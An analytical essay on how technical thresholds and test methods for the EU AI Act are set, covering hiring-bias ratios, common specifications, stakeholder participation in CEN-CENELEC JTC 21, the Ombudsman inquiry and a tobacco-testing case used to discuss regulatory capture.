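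Laux and colleagues propose the third pathway, "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to the decision could make the choice with good information. The hiring firm would have to publish its selection rates, and each employer, perhaps together with its staff, would decide whether to use the software.

This is better than leaving the matter to the vendor, but the Act gives it little support in hiring. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain systems for credit and insurance. An ordinary private employer has no such duty. It must tell applicants that it is using the system, but that notice could omit that the software selects women at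 70 percent of the men's rate.

The Act also allows member states to adopt rules more favourable to workers on how employers use AI, and allows collective agreements that do the same. A trade union and an employers' association could therefore agree that no company in their sector will use software with a ratio below 0.9. Both would have a mandate from their members, which is more than a vendor or a standards committee has. However, unions mainly represent people who already have jobs, so rejected applicants would still depend on others to look after their interests.

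### Common specifications

The Commission could take the decision itself by adopting common specifications, if two conditions in Article 41 of the Act are met. The first is that the Commission has requested a standard, but no organisation accepted the request, or the standard missed its deadline, does not comply with the request, or insufficiently addresses fundamental rights concerns. The second is that the Commission has not cited a standard covering the requirement and does not expect to cite one within "a reasonable period".

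For accuracy and bias, the missed deadline of August 2025 appears to satisfy the first condition. EN 18286 should not be an obstacle, because it mainly concerns quality management. The difficulty is that the Act does not define "reasonable period". The accuracy project restarted in August 2026, so the Commission could argue either that a standard will arrive in time or that it will not.

Concern about fundamental rights is a ground for common specifications, but the second condition fails once the Commission has cited a standard that covers the requirement. If the Commission cites a bias standard that lets vendors choose their own ratio, it may therefore no longer be able to set one itself, unless it has excluded that part from the citation.

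The procedure for common specifications is more public than a standards committee's, but it isn't parliamentary. The Commission must consult the advisory forum, a group of stakeholders in which CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats, and then submit the draft to a committee of member states, which can block it. A member state that thinks the specifications fall short of the law can ask the Commission to amend them. Article 41 gives the European Parliament no such right, although Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard. The Commission must also repeal common specifications once it has cited a standard on the same requirements. A standards committee could therefore replace the Commission's 0.9 with 0.8, provided that the Commission accepted the new standard.

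The delegation argument doesn't automatically favour the Commission. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on sea border patrols that the Council had adopted through an implementing procedure, because the rules involved political choices and could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature itself had to make them. Someone could argue that if a hiring ratio is too political for CEN to set, it is also too political for the Commission. The comparison is a stretch, though, since border guards can board ships and detain people.

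In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission explained why it was not planning any common specifications. It valued standardisation because the results reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, and it wanted to keep supporting JTC 21. It was also worried about the delays, and noted that any alternative would have to be ready by the time the duties applied.

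The first reason, about who has the best information, is a fair point about test methods but has little bearing on who should choose the ratio. The time constraint has eased, because legislators have since postponed the duties for hiring software to December 2027.

The Commission also faces opposition when it proposes to use this tool more widely. In 2025 it proposed, in the Omnibus IV package, to add common specifications to many other product laws. Industry associations replied in a *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications* that this would create "a parallel structure" and undermine the partnership between public authorities and industry. They described industry as the main contributor to European standards, so they were also defending their own influence.

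Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade agency, has less at stake. Its *Common Specifications* warns that adopting the proposal before the wider reform of standardisation could cause fragmentation and uncertainty, and that copyright questions remain unresolved. CEN and CENELEC (2026) similarly want technical specifications written by the EU's cybersecurity agency to remain a last resort.

These concerns about having two competing sets of technical rules are reasonable, but they would be much weaker if a common specification contained a single number and left the rest to the standard.

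### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems behind the revision. The delegation argument depends on this uncertainty.

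According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal sets clearer deadlines for standards the Commission requests and clarifies the use of common specifications as a "targeted fallback". It also lets the Commission make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under certain safeguards. Other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, and companies could use interim documents to help show conformity before a full standard is ready.

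The Commission expects these measures to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Even at four years, the accuracy project would finish in August 2030, well after the duties begin.

The person who decides the hiring ratio would depend on the route:

| Route | Who would write the ratio |
|---|---|
| Harmonised standard from CEN or CENELEC | The committee, as now |
| Standard requested from another organisation | That organisation's members |
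| Outside specification | Whoever wrote it, perhaps before the Commission took an interest |
| Interim document | The drafters, possibly before they have reached full agreement |
| Common specification | The Commission, with a committee of member states |

Only the last of these gives the choice to a public authority. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies, welcomes the opening to other organisations because many important software standards come from bodies that the EU does not formally recognise. That is a good reason to let them write test methods, but letting them make value judgments could make things worse, since an industry consortium may have no national votes, public enquiry or trade unions.

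ΕΕΛΛΑΚ also points out that the proposal's procedure for common specifications differs from the one in Omnibus IV, and wants the Commission to adopt a single approach that keeps these specifications as a last resort. CEN and CENELEC support faster standards but, according to Zazoom, think several parts of the proposal risk weakening the system it is meant to improve.

Early accounts of the proposal mention no rule that reserves value judgments for legislators. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the text (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026) and could add one. The rule could be short, requiring every request for a standard to identify the thresholds that affect fundamental rights and state who will set them.

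### A number that legislators did set

The AI Act contains one prominent technical number, in its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

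Engineers often estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens takes about $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about $1.02 \times 10^{25}$, which is above it. The threshold is a convention, much like four-fifths in American hiring, and legislators adopted it even though nobody thinks the extra trillion tokens suddenly makes the model dangerous.

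The legislators also made it possible to correct the threshold. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model does not present systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below it as presenting such risks. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, as it can with the limits for toys, and Parliament or the Council can object. These provisions undermine the claim that legislators can't set technical thresholds because technology moves too fast.

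However, the $10^{25}$ figure is a simpler case than a hiring threshold would be. It determines which developers have extra duties, not whether a product is good enough to sell, so a mistake mostly means unnecessary work for one developer or too little scrutiny of another. It is also based on the number of operations used to train a model, rather than on harm to anyone, and a developer can calculate that number without deciding whose interests count for more.

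Legislators could still borrow the design by providing that a selection ratio below 0.8 triggers an independent assessment, letting the vendor rebut the presumption with evidence, and allowing the Commission to update the number. That would place the political choice in legislation, in line with the delegation argument, and leave the test method to the committee.

The committee would keep a good deal of power even then. Take an employer that fills office and warehouse jobs with the same software:

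| | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Warehouse jobs | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 1.0 |
| All jobs together | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 0.47 |

The software selects women and men at the same rate within each type of job. Across all jobs, it selects women at less than half the rate of men, because most women applied for the office jobs, where it selects a smaller share of applicants. The employer's ratio is 1 if the standard requires testers to calculate it for each type of job, but falls far below the legislators' threshold of 0.8 if they must combine all the applications.

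## Who takes part in writing the AI standards

The vendor whose software is used to hire for office and warehouse jobs would want the bias standard to compare men and women within each type of job, which gives a ratio of 1.0. A women's rights group might prefer to compare them across all jobs, which gives 0.47. JTC 21 could truthfully report that both took part in the decision, because "participation" can mean being consulted, attending meetings, drafting the text or voting on it.

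A rights group has the least influence when it is only consulted. It can comment during the public enquiry, but it may not be in the room when JTC 21 deals with the comment. If it attends the meeting, it can answer a vendor's objection. An expert who drafts the text has even more influence, because everyone else has to argue for changes to it.

Only national standards bodies vote, under the weighted system. A firm or a union can influence a vote only by helping to settle its country's position in a "mirror committee", the national group that follows JTC 21's work.

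| Group | Consulted | Attends | Drafts | Can influence a national vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | Yes | Yes, often for several countries | Yes | In every country where they join the standards body |
| Consultancies | Yes | Yes | Yes | In every country where they join |
| Small firms | Yes | Mostly through SBS | Mostly through SBS | If they join |
| Academics | Yes | Some | Some | If they join |
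| Public authorities | Yes | The Commission observes; national authorities may join | National authorities may | If they join, or if they run the standards body |
| Trade unions | Yes | Through ETUC | Through ETUC | If national unions join |
| Consumer and rights groups | Yes | Through ANEC, Equinet and others | Through the same groups | If national groups join |

*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, explains that a company may join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. A vendor with offices in ten countries could therefore argue for the within-job comparison in ten national mirror committees. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee agreed, but they can also help shape it.

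Consultancies have the same access, and Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people in JTC 21. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interest they represent, so when one of them defends the within-job comparison, the other participants may not know whether that is the consultant's professional opinion or a client's position.

Fewer academics take part. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, a presentation at Lund University, argue that they should be much more involved. The university has supported membership of the Swedish AI committee, and any employee can get involved. This removes the fee, but a researcher who spends a year on clauses about test data will probably publish less.

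Commission officials only observe, but national authorities may take part. In a few countries, such as Luxembourg, the standards body is part of the government, so a public authority casts the country's vote.

### What the law guarantees

Article 5 of Regulation 1025/2012 requires the European standards organisations to "encourage and facilitate" appropriate representation of small firms, consumers, environmental groups and social groups such as workers. The regulation sets no quota and relies largely on four organisations that receive EU funding: SBS for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and ETUC for workers.

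According to CEN's *2025 Report to the European Commission*, the four organisations may take part at every stage, from proposing a project to revising the finished standard. They observe technical committees, send experts to working groups and have free online access to the European standards that drafts refer to. They also observe the general sessions of CEN's Technical Board, but not its members-only sessions, after which they receive a list of the decisions.

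Each of the four can also submit a formal Opinion on a draft during the enquiry and the final vote. ANEC, ECOS and ETUC gained this right in 2017 and SBS in September 2024. The committee must consider the Opinion and reply, particularly if it is unfavourable. In 2025 CEN received 57 Opinions on standards of all kinds, of which 38 were favourable, 15 unfavourable and 4 abstentions. An unfavourable Opinion doesn't stop a standard. If ETUC objected to the within-job comparison, JTC 21 would have to give it an explanation, but the national bodies could still approve the text.

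EU legislators tightened the rules on voting in 2022. Under Regulation 2022/2480, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request, start the projects needed to fulfil it, or adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. This mattered most for ETSI, the telecommunications standards organisation, where companies are members and vote directly. In CEN and CENELEC, national bodies already held the votes, so the main change was the separate count of votes from countries in the European Economic Area.

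The amendment prevents a technology company from voting directly on a requested standard, but it gives a trade union no vote either. Both have to work through the national bodies, so it matters who has a place there. CEN's survey of its members found that 88 percent had small firms represented at policy level, usually through business associations. Other interests depend heavily on the country:

- In Estonia, business and employers' associations sit on the standards body's board, but consumer, environmental and social groups have no representation at that level.
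- In Bulgaria, the best-known consumer organisation declined membership because it lacked the money.
- Austria passed a law that created a specialist agency to represent consumers and people with disabilities in standardisation.
- The British standards body supports a network of 50 consumer representatives, and the government pays their travel expenses.

These arrangements cover standards in general, and a seat on a governing board doesn't put anyone on the AI committee. Still, a Bulgarian consumer group that can't afford membership has little chance of influencing Bulgaria's vote on a bias standard.

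### How many of the experts come from industry

The published figures seem to contradict each other:

| Source | What it covers | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | 143 people in JTC 21 | LinkedIn profiles and other online material | 55% from companies and consultancies |
| European Commission, January 2025 | More than 200 experts in JTC 21 | Unspecified, with no official statistics | Industry is the majority |
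| JTC 21 questionnaire, March 2025 | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | Answers from the experts | Civil society, authorities, academics and independents are more than half |
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | National AI committees in France, the UK and the Netherlands | Published membership lists | 56%, 50% and 58% corporate |

Corporate Europe Observatory's list of JTC 21 members includes 54 people from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. It doesn't break down the other 29. It acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm everyone's membership, but sees no reason to assume a bias in who reports their membership online. There is reason to expect one, though, because a consultant may win clients by advertising a role in JTC 21, while a civil servant has much less to gain.

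The count is good evidence that many industry experts take part, but it misses too many people to establish an industry majority. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 experts, the search missed 57 of them. The corporate share would be 39 percent (78 of 200) if none of those 57 came from a company or consultancy, and 68 percent if all of them did.

In its January *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission wrote that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and in the same answer that it had no official figures. It could see the list of registered experts, but the platform records only which national body appointed each one. The statement adds little, since it was probably an informed impression from officials who attend the meetings.

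On 14 March 2025, JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group launched a questionnaire to collect data on experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The European Commission cited the questionnaire to the Ombudsman a year later, but did not give the number of replies or separate figures for each group. The results are on the committee's internal platform.

Outsiders cannot tell how far to trust the results of a diversity questionnaire without knowing the response rate. Suppose 110 of a committee's 200 experts come from industry. If 40 percent of them and 70 percent of the others reply, there will be 44 replies from industry and 63 from everyone else. The others would then make up 59 percent of respondents but only 45 percent of the committee.

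The category of "independents" is just as problematic. A self-employed consultant might choose that label, while Corporate Europe Observatory would count the same person under consultancies. In its own sample, 65 of 143 people (45 percent) work for neither a company nor a consultancy. If just 7 of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, that group would grow to 72, a slight majority. This assumes that the 29 people without a category all count as non-industry. Both findings could therefore be correct about the same committee, and the disagreement is partly about how to classify consultants.

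The national figures rest on better data, because the three standards bodies publish who sits on their AI committees. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the percentages in the table. Corporate Europe Observatory itself counts 30 industry members out of 52 in the Netherlands (58 percent), but describes the British share as "over half" rather than 50 percent. Only 2 of the 89 British members come from civil society. In France, civil society makes up 4 percent and academics 18 percent. These three countries can't represent all 34, and the rest are hard to check because many national bodies don't publish their lists.

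Membership lists don't show who does the work. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most 5 write the standards. This is a single anonymous account, but it is plausible for a large committee. If five people write the clause on comparing men and women, their employers matter much more than the employers of members who don't read the draft.

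The most useful data would show who attended each meeting, who proposed each change, and each person's employer or client. JTC 21's minutes record attendance, but they aren't public. The existing numbers indicate that industry is the largest single interest and that consumer and worker groups are a small minority. They don't show whether industry has more than half the seats, or whether its influence amounts to capture.

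### What taking part costs

A company that sells hiring software can treat standards work as a business expense, since a clause that suits its product saves it money later, but a women's rights group gets no such financial return. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and the work takes time that small organisations don't have. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described combining her members' feedback with active participation in meetings as a full-time job. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, an anonymous expert from a non-profit reported waiting nine months for access to documents.

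The EU partly funds these organisations. The table shows the average yearly grant to each, as reported by the European Commission, and the number of CEN groups open to it in 2025, as listed by CEN. The last column divides the grant by the number of groups.

| Organisation | Average yearly EU grant | CEN groups open to it | Grant per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS (small firms) | €1.65 million | 212 | €7,800 |
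| ANEC (consumers) | €1.37 million | 215 | €6,400 |
| ECOS (environment) | €833,000 | 236 | €3,500 |
| ETUC (workers) | €366,000 | 58 | €6,300 |

The grants cover standards on many subjects, from toys to packaging, and much of the money goes on policy work and publicity. The organisations don't attend every group open to them, so they can spend more on a priority such as AI. But €6,400 would pay for only a few weeks of a specialist's time, and work on a single AI standard takes years.

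A Commission evaluation in June 2025 concluded that EU funding mostly offsets the four organisations' costs. Critics may still be right that the funding is insufficient, because a grant can cover everything ETUC spends and still leave it with far fewer experts than a technology company can send. The Commission acknowledges that the four still struggle with the length of the process, its cost and a lack of standardisation skills.

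Other EU money goes to individuals. European Commission officials pointed to StandICT.eu, which funds experts who need support, and to grants for recruiting people from societal organisations, universities and small firms.

International work can double the expense. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, says the four organisations have no automatic right to take part in projects that ISO and IEC lead. A consumer group could prepare for a European meeting and then learn that the experts will settle the clause in an international committee it can't attend.

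### Posts without votes

Some of the funded organisations hold important posts even though they have no vote. SBS supplies the convenor of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Since convenors judge consensus, this post may have given SBS more influence over EN 18286 than many countries had. But SBS represents small firms, not consumers or workers. Small firms also sell AI systems, and though they may want clearer rules than a large vendor does, they also want rules that are cheap to follow.

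JTC 21 created the Inclusiveness task group in January 2023, after ETUC and SBS proposed it. ETUC leads the group, and a representative of ANEC recently became co-chair. The group meets monthly and issues the public newsletter on AI standards. After the questionnaire, it proposed measures to make the process more inclusive, but these are also on the internal platform.

ANEC has experts in all the working groups and set up its own task force on AI and consumers in April 2025. ECOS mostly monitors the work. The European Commission also names three other active groups: 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, the network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. The Commission says that clearly more civil society experts take part here than in work on other product safety laws. Those earlier numbers are easy to exceed,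 because committees on machines or radios had less reason to recruit experts on discrimination.

It's much harder to find out what these groups have changed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning and pushing for clear requirements on consumer protection. It doesn't name any clause that ANEC's comments changed, and there appears to be no public record of ETUC, ECOS or SBS changing one either. For example, the drafters removed "improvement" from EN 18286's scope after the enquiry, but outsiders can't see whether a company, a consumer group or a Commission official suggested removing it.

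The comments may still have had an effect. Participants from civil society told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups, and most successful drafting suggestions can't be identified in a finished document. But BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) rightly distinguishes being present from having an impact. To measure the impact on EN 18286, someone would have to check which of the 1,288 enquiry comments JTC 21 accepted, grouped by who sent them.

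### What the confidentiality rules cover

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in their work. A drafter of the bias standard therefore shouldn't give a journalist the latest text, even if it contains the within-job comparison the journalist is writing about. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) tells readers who want details of a draft to contact their national standards body.

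The code of conduct also restricts naming other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a commitment to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of others. The fuller wording in the Commission's reply applies only when someone uses information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows naming people who consent. Many policy discussions have a similar rule so that people can speak frankly. The code's wording doesn't clearly forbid publishing a list of members, although one non-profit expert understood the rules to forbid even discussing who was on the committee.

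The Commission cited data protection and copyright for not releasing the lists and minutes, and pointed out that anyone can apply to join through a national body. Copyright may justify withholding draft text, which CEN and CENELEC's members will later sell, but it has little bearing on whether to disclose experts' employers. Data protection is a more serious reason, since the lists name individuals. But France, the UK and the Netherlands already publish the members of their national committees, and JTC 21 could publish totals by type of employer without naming anyone.

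JTC 21 has been more open than most such committees. In autumn 2024 its chair published an overview of several dozen projects and called this "highly unusual" for a standardisation committee. It also has a public website and a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described these efforts to the Ombudsman.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. It had received no answer by 16 July, when it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In August the Commission replied that the responsible department didn't hold the documents.

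The complaint argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission must ensure that their writers work openly and represent a fair balance of interests. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups. Under these rules, JTC 21 would have to publish its minutes, its working documents and its experts' affiliations, consultants would have to disclose their clients, and the Commission would have to improve the balance of interests.

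The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, she wrote that the committees would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect several confidential documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

The Commission answered on 12 February 2026 and rejected the expert-group rules for three reasons. Expert groups advise the Commission on policy and legislation, which is different work from writing standards. Their members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive JTC 21 of expertise it needs. And CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own procedures, so the Commission would first have to assess how disclosure might affect their business model.

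The argument about conflicts of interest has some merit, because a committee on hiring software that excluded everyone who builds it would probably write poor tests. But the Commission's 2016 rules apply the conflict-of-interest declaration to members who join in a personal capacity and promise to act independently. Other members may openly represent an interest or an organisation, and a company or lobby group that does so must be in the EU's public register of lobbyists. JTC 21 could adopt this second arrangement, which would let a hiring vendor's expert keep drafting while everyone knew who paid for the expert's time.

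Anjinho continued the inquiry after the reply. On 30 April 2026 she wrote, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee and promotes inclusiveness, but that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness, and how it would handle requests for minutes and lists of participants, on which the Court of Justice had not ruled.

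In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews standards meaningfully before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also stressed that transparency matters in designing any measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law, and suggested ways to encourage the standards bodies to be more open, though the published summary doesn't list these suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

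An Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding, and the Commission can't rewrite CEN and CENELEC's internal rules. But the Commission does write the standardisation requests, and the current AI request already requires them to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part. If the Commission extends or replaces that request when it expires in February 2027, it could also require them to publish how many experts each interest group supplied for each draft, with consultants counted under the clients who pay them.

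## What capture would mean and what the evidence shows

Showing that companies have captured the AI standards requires evidence of who was in a position to influence a clause, what they did to it, and why. A complete list of JTC 21's experts and their clients would provide only the first of these.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give a strict definition. An industry captures a rule when it deliberately and repeatedly steers the rule away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show:

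- a benchmark, meaning an account of the public interest that critics could prove wrong
- a shift in the rule away from that benchmark and towards the industry's interest
- a cause, meaning deliberate action by the industry that plausibly produced an appreciable part of the shift

Carpenter and Moss accept that this will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses of capture are currently far more common. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad regulator. Olney expected the regulator to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only what one interested lawyer predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that the railroads captured the regulator.

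A committee can be full of vendors, and depend on them, without being captured. Suppose a vendor's engineer tells JTC 21 that hiring software often can't read scanned CVs. The committee needs to know this and might not hear it from anyone else. In a law review article, Reiss (2014) argues that a close relationship with industry can give a regulator better information and increase compliance. It would look more like capture if the engineer proposed leaving scanned CVs out of the test, knowing that the software does badly on them.

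Honest agreement can look like capture too. A vendor may want a fixed test method so that customers can compare its product with its rivals', and a trade union may want the same method to check the vendor's claims. The vendor's gain doesn't show that it distorted the rule. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

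Capture could also come from interests other than the regulated industry. Firms that sell testing and audits take part in JTC 21 too, and they could profit from a test that is more burdensome than the public needs.

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or completely replacing the rule. A lax accuracy standard could fairly easily amount to strong capture. Because the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the inspector, applicants could be worse off with such a standard than with none.

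### Cigarettes that pass on a machine

An EU directive limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. Because these limits are in the directive, a standards committee can't change them. But the directive also requires laboratories to measure emissions using ISO's methods, in which a machine smokes the cigarette.

Many cigarette filters have tiny ventilation holes. When the machine takes a puff, it draws in air through the holes, which dilutes the smoke. Smokers partly cover the holes with their lips or fingers, as RIVM's *How are TNCO values determined?* explains. (RIVM is the Dutch public health institute whose calculations lay behind the lead limit for toys.)

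Suppose a cigarette yields 20 milligrams of tar with the holes closed. If 60 percent of each puff is air from the holes, the machine measures roughly 8 milligrams, and the cigarette passes. A smoker who covers all the holes gets much closer to 20.

A stricter method, called Canadian Intense or WHO Intense, blocks the holes. It also uses puffs of 55 millilitres every 30 seconds instead of 35 millilitres every minute, so blocking the holes doesn't explain the whole difference in results. RIVM tested 100 cigarettes this way in 2018. According to Dutch News' *Tar, nicotine in cigarettes far exceed official test results* (2018), all but one exceeded the legal limits, and Marlboro Prime had 26 times the tar listed on its label.

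RIVM later tested every filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands. It reported in *Smokers inhale more tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide* that every brand exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide, and only three met the limit for nicotine.

The ISO method also makes brands look more different than they are. RIVM found the largest gaps between the two methods in cigarettes with low ISO readings, which mostly have heavily ventilated filters. With the ventilation holes blocked, the brands' readings were more alike. A smoker who switched to a brand with a low official reading could therefore gain much less than the figures suggest.

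Enforcement can loosen the limit further. Dutch News' *Four in 10 cigarettes break rules on tar and nicotine* (2019) describes Dutch tests in which many cigarettes exceeded the limits even under the ISO method, some by almost 30 percent for tar. The safety authority did not fine the makers, citing a margin of error of 20 percent for tar and nicotine and 25 percent for carbon monoxide. The 20 percent margin doesn't obviously excuse the highest tar results.

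### What the courts decided about the method

In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation asked the safety authority to ensure that filter cigarettes met the limits. The authority refused, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-160/20. According to the Court's press release, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the ISO method was valid and bound the manufacturers. But it did not bind the general public, including groups such as the foundation, because the EU had not published it in the Official Journal.

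The Rotterdam court then ruled that the method was inconsistent with the directive because it took too little account of how smokers block the filter. It gave the authority six weeks to start enforcing the limits properly, according to Dutch News' *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022). The ruling was appealed, and the appeal court sent further questions to the EU Court of Justice.

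In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the foundation was entitled to free access to the ISO standards (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). But it found that everyone in the case already had access to them, so the foundation could not rely on a different method to get cigarettes withdrawn from sale. TabakNee, a Dutch anti-smoking website, concludes in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* that changing the method is now up to the Commission.

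The foundation therefore gained the right to read the test but could no longer have a court apply a better one. AI standards should be easier to dispute than the ISO method, which the tobacco directive makes compulsory. AI standards are voluntary, and an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity with other evidence.

### Did the tobacco industry capture the test?

One possible benchmark is what smokers actually inhale, since the directive is meant to protect health. By that benchmark, the shift is huge. But legislators adopted the 10 milligram limit and the ISO method together, and they might have chosen a higher limit with a stricter method. Keeping the limit but switching to WHO Intense would have banned practically every filter cigarette on the Dutch market. If the benchmark is what the legislators chose, there was arguably no shift.

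There is good evidence that the tobacco industry shaped the method. In *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, Bialous and Yach (2001) studied internal tobacco company documents released through American lawsuits. They concluded that the industry, through its research association CORESTA, had played a major role in supplying the evidence and proposals behind ISO's tobacco standards, including those on tar and nicotine. EU legislators still decided for themselves to use the method.

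Manufacturers could have put holes in their filters even if independent scientists had written the test. Preventing manufacturers from writing a test wouldn't stop them from designing products to do well on it.

Whether or not this was capture, the case shows that a test method can remove most of a limit's practical value. The limit still caps the amount measured by the machine, but it is a poor guide to what a smoker inhales.

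### The case against the AI committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory argued that large technology companies were using four main tactics to keep the AI standards weak. They send many experts, benefit from a process that smaller groups find hard to follow, influence national delegations, and move work to ISO and IEC, where industry is even more dominant. (A fifth tactic concerns the code of practice for general-purpose models, which is not a harmonised standard.)

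The evidence comes largely from interviews with more than ten people active in AI standardisation. One anonymous expert had seen apparent consensus among people from seven countries who turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, explained that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions. Companies can submit their internal policies, and the closer the standard stays to those policies, the less the companies have to change. Of the seven ISO/IEC projects with a listed editor, six had an editor from a company.

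Most of this evidence describes opportunities to influence standards rather than actual changes to their text. The main exception is ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission judged unsuitable for the AI Act. One expert described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for quality management. A Microsoft employee had been its editor at the international level and was also the editor of JTC 21's corresponding project. The dispute over using it delayed the work by more than a year.

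The AI Act defines risk in terms of harm, which provides a clear benchmark. The same expert thought ISO's definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. If JTC 21 had relied on ISO's definition, the shift away from the Act's would have been easy to demonstrate.

But that shift didn't happen. The committee agreed to review ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and diverge from it where necessary, and eventually produced EN 18286. At most, this was a failed attempt at capture that caused a delay.

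The companies' intent is also uncertain. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 worldwide may want Europe to accept it simply to avoid running a second system. CEN and CENELEC's agreements with ISO and IEC also favour using international standards where they are suitable. Proving capture would require evidence, such as minutes or emails, that the standard's supporters acknowledged it fell short of the Act and pushed for it anyway, and no such evidence is public.

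For accuracy, robustness and bias, there is too little evidence to test the accusation of capture. The drafts are confidential, so outsiders can't compare earlier and later versions to see whether a clause was weakened. That is a reason to withhold judgment, but it doesn't clear the companies.

### The replies and the later evidence

The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's majority was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that it reviews standards before citing them and that governments and the European Parliament have the right to object. When asked about a committee meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office, it said that national standards bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the next meeting was at a university in Bath.

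Expertise explains why companies are present, but it doesn't answer the accusation that they weakened the rules. The point about review is stronger, because the Commission did rule out ISO/IEC 42001. However, officials could find the fault in that standard by comparing two definitions of risk. They would have much more trouble noticing that a test leaves out the applicants a product handles badly.

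CEN and CENELEC did not respond to Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants. In a statement attached to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, they cited the public enquiry and their extra efforts to inform the public. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, partly agreed with the critics. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders preferred best practice to enforceable requirements and that large corporations typically had more resources than non-profit groups.

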